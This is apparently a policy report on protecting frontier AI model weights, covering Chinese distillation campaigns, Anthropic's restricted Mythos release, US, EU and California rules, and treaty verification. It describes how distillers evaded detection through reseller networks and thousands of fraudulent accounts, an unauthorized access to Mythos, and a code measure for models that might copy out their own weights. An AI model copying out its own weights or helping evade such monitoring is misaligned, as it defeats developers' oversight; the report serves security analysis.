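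Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies need intermediaries. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models and obscure who sent them. The companies also go through cloud providers, and they buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a model's developer blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

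Spreading the work over so many accounts makes a campaign hard to notice. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 700 per account. If a campaign lasted a month, each account would average about 23 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Someone has to compare many accounts to see that their requests all target the same narrow skills.

Limits on outgoing data don't help much against distillation either, because the data leaves as ordinary answers to customers. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude this way. At four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, and the upper figure is about the size of Kimi K3's weights.

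### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies give no direct evidence that the state directed the companies.

The Chinese state could benefit from a distillation campaign it did not order, so for someone worried about a rival state, it matters little whether the government or a company started it. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research on distillation, including work on how to avoid detection. Many of the researchers work for institutions linked to the military or the defence industry. China already uses distilled models, or plans to use them, for surveillance, military and cyber operations.

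### Defences against distillation

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use the maximum their subscription allows, and share what they find with competitors and cloud providers, since no single company sees a whole campaign. They also recommend quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, for instance with shallower reasoning.

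The last measure works only if the distiller doesn't notice it, so honest customers flagged by mistake won't know about it either. Suppose a filter catches all 24,000 fraudulent accounts but also flags one in 1,000 of 10 million honest ones. Then 10,000 honest customers get worse answers, and their accounts make up almost 30% of those flagged. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers about such changes, but a developer first has to identify them.

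Suing the distillers would be difficult. Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft under current American law, because anyone with an account can get the model's answers and copyright doesn't protect them. Using false identities to get around a ban is more likely to be illegal, under computer fraud law. Sokhansanj therefore wants governments to focus on fraudulent access instead of giving AI companies new property rights over their models' answers.

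### China's reply

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress in AI to technological self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Two days after the accusation, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) noted that the foreign ministry had not addressed the specific allegations and that, as far as anyone knew, neither had the companies.

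The charge of a double standard has some basis. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* mentions that American developers also face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work. But the charge doesn't address the allegation that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts to access models they were not allowed to use.

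### How much distillation helped

Outside researchers doubt that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Lambert thinks MiniMax and Moonshot obtained enough data to noticeably improve the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model, contained 20 billion tokens. But Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese models can do. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps but thinks Chinese companies would not slow down massively without it.

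DeepSeek is the sceptics' best example. Its 150,000 exchanges would total less than 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of the Olmo dataset, even at 25,000 tokens each, the upper end of Lambert's range. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek allegedly also used three other companies' models. Just Security, an online policy journal, reports that OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The journal concludes that engineering alone doesn't explain China's efficiency.

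The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a government order suspended it for part of that month, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Fable 5's answers could therefore have influenced only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

Distillation may be better for catching up with a rival than for overtaking it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats training on a rival's output mainly as a way to catch up. But a distilled model can outperform the original in particular skills. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample to the White House's April 2026 claim that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals.

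### From one state to everyone

Anthropic warns that if a company publishes the weights of a distilled model, the copied abilities spread beyond any single government's control. If the agencies are right that Fable 5's answers helped train Kimi K3, this has already happened, because anyone can now download Kimi K3 and run it without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. Even someone who worries only about terrorists therefore has a reason to care what Chinese companies obtain.

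Stolen weights might spread less than distilled models, since, as Banerjee argues, a state would probably keep its theft quiet. A company that distils a model has more reason to release the result openly, because an open release attracts users. Kimi K3 is already gaining users in the United States.

The company can also deny what it did more easily, because a student's weights differ from its teacher's and similar answers prove little when so many models are trained on one another's outputs. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* looked for similarities between models' answers and for models that misidentified themselves. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

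A state could keep stolen weights secret and still spread their abilities. It could give the weights to a company, which would distil the model in private and publish the student. The company would need no false accounts and would face no monitoring. It could also use the original distillation method, because it could read the model's output probabilities. Banerjee's secret-phrase test might not detect the student, because the company wouldn't know to include the phrase in the training data.

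Banerjee's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that the stolen file would stay secret, but a weaker reason to expect that the model's abilities would. A government might forbid publication if it wanted those abilities for its own hackers or researchers, but allow publication if it cared more about its companies' market share.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

A developer can make both distillation and misuse harder by choosing its customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

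Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. Participants could use the model through the same cloud platforms as other versions of Claude, but did not get its weights.

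In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It also released Fable 5 to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* describes filters on Fable 5 that send requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model.

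Since October, security professionals have applied for Mythos and other models with looser filters through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
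| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, since Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID, and organisations give their registration details. Anthropic normally keeps a record of what participants do with the models, and it can withdraw access at any time. Customers who want to use the models in security work for their own clients need separate approval.

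### Who got in without permission

On 7 April, the first day of the restricted release, a handful of people from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier's systems, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from another company. Two weeks later, its members were reportedly still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

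As with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, someone with legitimate access played a part. The consequences were smaller because the group could only send requests to the model, and Anthropic could end that access once it found the group, which was impossible with LLaMA's leaked weights. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would have been more dangerous, because in two weeks it might have found zero-days that it could use long after losing access.

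Vetting will always let in a few of the wrong people. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, and each user is 99.9% likely to be trustworthy. The chance that at least one of those 5,000 people is untrustworthy is more than 99%. If all of them could copy the weights, a leak would be almost certain. If they can use the model only through an API, Anthropic has a record of what each person does and can close the account.

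### Who went without the defensive benefit

By June, about 200 organisations had access, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Some organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

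Government decisions also affected who could use the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly gained access in early June. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an American export order cut off the agency's access later that month, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the preview version. The US government soon allowed trusted cyber defenders to use Mythos 5 again, and by early July it had lifted the restrictions on foreign nationals.

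Organisations without access still benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in Linux or a web browser, because everyone who installs the update is safer, including in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. But these fixes don't help a hospital with flaws found only in its own specialised software.

Wider access would also bring less benefit than these numbers suggest, because finding flaws is no longer the hardest part. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. In August, the company announced $35 million in free use to help open-source developers with this work, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

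Restricting Mythos gives defenders only limited time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. By the end of that month, the Chinese security company 360 had announced its own counterparts to Mythos.

### China's move to guard its own models

China may also start restricting access to its best models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relays a July Reuters report that officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. The officials had also considered using the national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. These were only discussions, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the same month.

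If China did stop its companies from publishing their best weights, that would help prevent proliferation everywhere. Small groups would wait longer for a capable open model, and abilities that Chinese companies had distilled from American models would spread less. American companies' efforts to keep their own weights from terrorists would then be more effective.

The effect on rivalry between the two states is less clear. American analysts would lose the chance to study the best Chinese models, and American spies would have a reason to steal them. China would also have its own secrets to protect, which might make it more interested in rules against theft.

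### Open, vetted and closed access

The table compares four ways to release a model, from the most open to the most closed.

| Who can use the model | Preventing proliferation | Preventing a rival state from gaining it | Help for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights | Fails on release | Fails on release | Available to all |
| Anyone, through a filtered API | Depends on the filters | Exposed to distillation, and weights in many buildings | Available to all, except for blocked tasks |
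| Vetted users, through an API | Strong, if the developer monitors use | Makes distillation harder to hide | Limited to those selected |
| The developer's staff only | Strongest, until others build a similar model | Strongest, and allows an isolated network | Only what the developer does itself |

Vetted access lets defenders start using a model before other companies catch up, so it is the better choice for someone who mainly fears criminals and terrorists with hacking skills. Closed access appears safest under both aims, but it gives defenders no early start. If similar models become public a year later, attackers and defenders will get them on the same day. The case for vetted access is weaker for a model whose main danger is help with a pathogen, since far fewer people need that ability for defence.

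For someone worried about a rival state, whether to restrict a model's release depends on what the model can do. If it can automate AI research, giving outsiders access adds risk and does little to protect anyone. If its main strength is finding software flaws, keeping it closed leaves power grids and hospitals exposed to a state that may soon have a similar model.

Vetting users also makes distillation harder. If MiniMax had sent its 13 million requests through an organisation with 25 approved users, each user would have had to send 520,000. But vetting doesn't make the weights harder to steal when the model runs in the same clouds as the public version.

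Anthropic could change this, because a small group of users needs few chips. If 500 of the 5,000 people in the earlier example sent a request at once, about 250 chips could handle them at the speed Lambda measured. Even if automated agents sent a hundred times as many requests, the chips needed would still fit in one large, well-guarded data centre.

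## The US export rule on weights and the EU code of practice

Companies mostly decide where they keep their weights and how well they guard them, but governments began making rules about both in 2025. The United States adopted an export rule in January 2025, mainly to keep the most advanced closed weights from China. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice that names no country and under which developers state which attackers they defend against.

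### Which weights and which countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the American rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the list of products and technology that need an export licence.

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that 4E091 covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. That many operations would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40% of their top speed. BIS used computing power as a rough measure of a model's abilities.

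The threshold could also rise automatically as better models were published. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online archive's copy of the rule, a closed model was exempt if its training used fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model.

| Who would receive the weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| A company based in the United States or one of 18 allies, for a site outside the embargoed countries | No licence needed if the site met security conditions |
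| A company based in most other countries, such as Poland or India | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
| A company based in China, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |

BIS treated Poland and India much better than China on chips, but it would normally have refused weights to companies from all three. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS was worried because Chinese companies had already bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and weights are even easier to pass on, since anyone with a copy can send it across the world in moments.

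In its announcement, BIS also warned that better models would help malicious actors develop chemical and biological weapons. Refusing most of the world's companies limits how many parties hold the weights, which helps prevent proliferation. But the rule sorted companies by where they were headquartered, which is much more useful for judging which government might get the weights than for judging whether an employee might leak them.

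American export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. In the weights rule, BIS waived this for permanent employees of American and allied companies, so a Chinese citizen on OpenAI's staff could have worked with the weights without a licence. The waiver avoided the loss of researchers that Hendrycks fears, but it did not address the Chinese government's ability to pressure such employees.

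### Security conditions for copies abroad

A company that wanted to store weights abroad without a licence had to meet conditions on the building, the computers and the staff:

- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud systems, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. It also needed guards or intrusion alarms, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
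- The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used. The company had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface to the weights.
- Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could enter without an escort. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

If an interface was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a few narrow functions, such as answering requests or fine-tuning. Leaking a 2-terabyte file in six months requires a speed of about 1 megabit per second. An interface just below that speed could still leak almost two full copies a year, about 200 times RAND's example limit for SL3.

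Overall, the conditions resemble RAND's SL3, which is not meant to stop skilled state hackers. BIS wrote the rule with China in mind, but the conditions would have done more to prevent proliferation than to stop a Chinese intelligence service. They also applied only to exports, so a company that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet them, even though Chinese hackers can attack servers there too.

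### Why BIS exempted open weights

The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had published. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that it did not "in any way inhibit" publication. An American company could therefore have published its best model's weights online without a licence, making them available to everyone, including the Chinese military. It would have needed a licence to give the same weights only to a Polish bank, and BIS would probably have refused.

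American export controls do not cover published technology, as the National Law Review notes, and this is one reason the rule exempts open weights. BIS could not easily have restricted them without weakening a principle that also lets scientists publish their research.

BIS also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. This was reasonable in January 2025, when the largest American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the threshold. China would also have gained little from it, because DeepSeek had just published a model of similar quality.

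The judgement followed a 2024 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future models. The finding was explicitly provisional and concerned models far weaker than those of late 2026, so it offers little guidance on whether a company should publish a model that can find zero-days or speed up AI research.

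The moving threshold is easier to defend than the exemption for publishing a new model, because requiring a licence for a closed model protects very little once anyone can download an equally good one. But the threshold also allowed a Chinese company to lift American controls by publishing a strong model. If the rule had still applied in July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 would probably have ended controls on many older American models. Only models ahead of the best open one would have stayed under control, perhaps for three to six months each.

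Someone who mainly wants to prevent proliferation would almost reverse these priorities, because publishing weights adds far more risk than keeping a copy in a well-guarded Polish data centre.

### The withdrawal of the rule

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Industry and several of America's partners protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The security conditions were not due to apply until January 2026, so no company had to meet them.

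The formal repeal took another 18 months. The government's online code of regulations still contained the licence exception for weights in August 2026, as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, and American export law no longer has a classification for model weights. The government can still intervene in individual cases, as it did in June 2026 with the order that cut the EU's cybersecurity agency off from Mythos.

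The repeal probably makes little difference to theft, because someone stealing weights would not apply for an export licence anyway. It matters more for companies' own decisions, such as storing weights in a country with weak security or selling a copy to a foreign customer. Companies that already keep their weights closed have strong commercial reasons to be careful about both.

### The EU's Security Goal

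The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to comply.

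A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must define a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. In deciding whom to expect, the developer must consider its models' current and probable future capabilities.

States are therefore not on the compulsory list, and a developer has to include them only if it expects them to attack. A company whose model could automate AI research would find it hard to argue that no state wants the weights. But the company judges this first, and the Commission's AI Office would have to challenge its judgement. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final code sets no level.

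The code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Anthropic has signed the code, so its Security Goal must also cover the insiders ASL-3 leaves out.

The code names no rival state, which makes sense because developers from any country can sign it, and different countries have different rivals. As a result, however, it gives no guidance on how much security a developer needs against a leading intelligence service.

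The code also lists security measures. A developer may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives, and may phase them in as its models become more capable.

| Area | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Copies | A register of every device and place that holds the weights, and alerts if someone copies them to an unapproved device |
| Storage and use | Strong encryption, and confidential computing where appropriate |
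| Access | Approval for each person and program, reviews at least every six months, and limits on outgoing data |
| Insiders | Background checks, and confined environments for models that might copy out their own weights |
| Testing | Simulated attacks, outside reviews and continuous monitoring |

The register would help with forgotten copies, which matter to both aims. Most of the other measures also appear in RAND's SL2 and SL3. Confidential computing goes beyond those levels, but the qualifier "where appropriate" makes it easy for a developer to delay it.

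Like the American rule, the code requires no protection for a model weaker than one anyone can download, and the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. But before releasing a model, openly or otherwise, a signatory must assess whether doing so would create unacceptable risks, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The code therefore covers open release, the most direct form of proliferation, which the American rule deliberately left unrestricted.

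### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Act's duties for these developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

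Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that has not signed must show in some other way that its security is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, although the Act applies to any that offer their models in the EU.

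Signatories must also report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning about them. Regulators could therefore know about thefts that the public does not. But developers can only report thefts they notice, so the duty is more useful against clumsy thieves than against a patient state.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure but does not set a required level of security. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They must also follow the framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

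A company could comply with a framework that covers only amateur hackers, provided it said so and did what it promised. Customers, journalists and legislators could then criticise the choice, although the company may withhold details that would weaken its security.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to California, but a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers would not have to report a theft by a rival state that quietly used the model for research, and would have to report a theft by terrorists only after an attack with the weights had killed or injured someone.

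### Controlling chips instead of weights

BIS repealed 4E091 in a rule about chips, which aims to hold back China in a different way. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

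The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule added to the confusion. Quartz (2026) relayed questions about whether Chinese companies had used the lack of enforcement to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) responded that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad had needed a licence before the rule and still did. Its response covered buying chips, but renting them remained legal.

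The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

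The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that once made a model subject to 4E091. But they could run 23 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

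A Chinese company might stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres. It could run many copies of a finished model this way, since the copies don't need to communicate, but training a new model usually requires fast links between all the chips. The rule therefore does more to slow China's training of its own models than to stop it from using stolen ones.

Unlike guarding weights, limiting computing power still works after a theft. It also applies to open models and to abilities gained through distillation. But China can run stolen weights on the chips it already has, and a government that wants to hide a theft would probably avoid foreign data centres.

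The rule does almost nothing to prevent proliferation. The small group in the earlier example needs 96 chips, about an eighth of the limit, and the limit applies only if the group works for a company based in an embargoed country.

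## Proposals for a US–China agreement and the effect of security on racing

Some researchers think the United States and China will eventually have to limit dangerous AI development together, beyond the export rules and company standards each country adopts alone. Better security for model weights could help, because a treaty cannot control stolen copies. But better security could also give both countries a stronger reason to race.

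### How security could speed up a race

Suppose the two countries are competing to build a model that can automate AI research. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner won't stay ahead for long. Both governments then have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing, so they have less reason to take risks to come first. If theft is nearly impossible, the loser stays behind, which gives both more reason to hurry.

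In an invented example, winning is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth −10. Let *q* be the chance that a theft puts the two countries level, which is worth 0 to each. On average, winning is then worth 10(1 − q) and losing −10(1 − q), a gap of 20(1 − q). Suppose also that a country in a close race can add 10 percentage points to its chance of winning by skipping safety tests, but that this adds a 1% chance of a disaster worth −100, an average loss of 1.

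| Chance of theft (q) | Value of winning | Value of losing | Gap | Gain from skipping tests, before the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | −9 | 18 | 1.8 |

Skipping the tests does a country more good than harm only when theft is unlikely. If both countries skip them, neither becomes more likely to win, and both face a greater risk of disaster.

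*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument from two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. Everyone would invest and race if theft were impossible, because the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others.

The post's author admits that this fits the real world badly. State hackers could almost certainly steal the leading companies' models, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round. Investors are probably paying for future revenue, and a government that steals a model and keeps quiet about it takes few of the company's customers, so the argument applies better to governments than to companies.

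Even governments may not think this way. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). American companies' defences against theft by states were weak at the time, but he evidently still thought winning was important.

### What the payoffs leave out

The example assumes that a theft removes the winner's whole advantage. In practice, the thief may steal the model after the winner has used it for months, or may have too few chips to catch up. If a theft removes only half the advantage, the gap is 20(1 − q/2), or 12 at q = 0.8 and 19 at q = 0.1. Skipping the tests then gains 1.2 or 1.9, which is worthwhile in both cases, so better security would not change the decision.

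The same two gaps result if only one country's weights are vulnerable, because theft can then equalize the outcome only when that country wins. This case may be more realistic if, as Arnold argues, American companies are much easier to spy on than Chinese ones.

The prospect of theft can also make the leader hurry, because a government that expects to lose its model within months has a reason to use it before the rival has a copy. The race continues after a theft. If both countries tighten their security after discovering one, they start the next stage almost level, with the full gap of 18 at stake.

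A secure leader with a long lead has less reason to hurry. If it is a year ahead, skipping tests might add only 2 percentage points to its chance of winning. At q = 0.1, that gain is worth 0.36, which is too little to justify skipping them. Security is therefore most likely to worsen a race when the two countries are already close, as they seem to be now.

The racing argument is also a much weaker objection to security meant to prevent proliferation. Defences at RAND's SL3 could stop most criminals and terrorists while leaving China's chance of success almost unchanged, so they would hardly affect the gap between the US and China. *Hot Take* leaves misuse out of its argument and says the case for better security is much stronger for anyone who mainly worries about misuse.

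### Keeping the option to slow down

A country with weak security may be unable to slow down even if it wants to. If an American company switches off a new model because it is too dangerous, a stolen copy in China can keep running. According to the lost-lead argument, a theft can also take away time the company had hoped to spend on safety.

Security could make a treaty unnecessary for a while. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the United States might keep its lead through strict chip controls and very strong protection for weights. The US government could then restrict frontier development through domestic law without fearing that others would continue theirs, at least in the short term.

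MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes a similar sequence. The United States could halt its own development first and use its lead to negotiate with China. Halting would be a sacrifice, so it would show China that the American government took the danger seriously. If the United States had little or no lead, it would probably need China to stop at the same time.

This is a good reply to the racing argument if the leader would use the option to slow down. A government that cares most about winning might use its secure lead to go faster. In that case, only an agreement would slow either country, and each would want proof that the other was keeping to it.

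### Why an agreement depends on secure weights

If the two countries agreed that certain models may run only with particular safeguards, inspectors could check compliance only if they knew about every copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. This monitoring would miss a copy held anywhere else, whether a terrorist, a spy or one of the owner's employees took it.

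Ordinary security assumes that the owner wants to keep the weights where they are. Security under a treaty would also have to guard against the owner, because its government could order staff to take a copy to a secret site. Guards who answer only to that government would not reassure the other side. A rule that two people must approve each access would help if one of them answered to the other country. MIRI's agenda raises the possibility that governments would have to gather AI chips in a few locations to guard against insiders acting for their own country.

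Hidden copies are a particular problem for treaties that require countries to give something up. Countries destroyed existing warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and others could confirm it. An AI treaty might require countries to delete models that can automate AI research, because a country with such models could quickly resume dangerous development even with few chips. MIRI's researchers think deletion would be difficult to verify. A country could delete every copy in its data centres and still keep one on a hidden drive.

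The same problem makes early security valuable. If China secretly stole a model in 2027 and signed a treaty in 2029, inspectors watching every American data centre would never find the stolen copy. Both countries would need to have guarded their weights well for years before signing.

### Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

The access an inspector needs to catch a violation may also be enough to steal model weights. Scher and Thiergart review ways to reduce this conflict between verification and security.

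| Method | What the other country can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | The chips stay in their data centre | Foreign officials enter the building |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Inspectors re-run a sample of past work | The data centre's records are honest | Both countries need a data centre they trust |
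| A cap limits data between groups of chips | The groups are not training a large model together | Inspectors need access to the site |
| A secure processor watches each chip | The chip is doing the work its owner declared | The processor has to resist tampering by a state |
| Both countries approve tests that run in sealed hardware | The model's test results | Current chips may not withstand attack by a state |

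A chip can prove its rough location by replying to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing.

To check for secret training, inspectors can compare a data centre's records with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for all but 200,000 of those hours. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 72 million chip-hours, so 360 such data centres would have to pool their unexplained hours to complete one in a month. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across many sites could make it easier to cheat this way, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

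The same 200,000 hours could run eight copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 all month. Records accurate enough to rule out secret training could therefore miss secret use of a stolen or hidden model, which is another reason to secure the weights.

Capping the rate at which groups of chips exchange data with the outside helps both to restrict training and to slow the theft of weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow link to everything else. The chips can answer users, but they cannot exchange the large updates needed for joint training with other groups. At the speed Lambda measured, 128 chips would need to send about 76 kilobits a second to answer users. With a cap at that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte file would take more than six years. The cap would also prevent anyone from quickly loading a forbidden model over the network,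 though not from a drive carried in by hand.

Sealed hardware addresses the conflict most directly. Both countries would approve the test program, the hardware would run it on the weights, and neither country would see the other's secrets. The hardware could also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But both countries would have to trust the chips, and the United States designs most of the best ones. China might suspect a backdoor, and the history of Crypto AG gives it some reason to.

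Most of these methods needed years of further research when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and the two list protection for weights among the work that has to start early. They think physical inspections could often replace these methods until the technology is ready. Such inspections would be hard to combine with SL5, because they would let Chinese officials into American data centres, and SL5 is meant to keep such people away from the weights. Poor security would make inspections easier to accept in one respect, because admitting inspectors gives away less if spies already know most of what happens in a building.

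### Whether some security is harmful

One of the roughly 400 research questions in MIRI's agenda is whether security for AI development is bad because it hides projects from other countries. The researchers ask which kinds of security might be harmful and leave the question open. Elsewhere, they call for protection against both states and non-state groups, and ask how companies could reach SL5. They also suggest that fairly weak security might be useful if it let countries see one another's progress, which is the reasoning behind MAIM.

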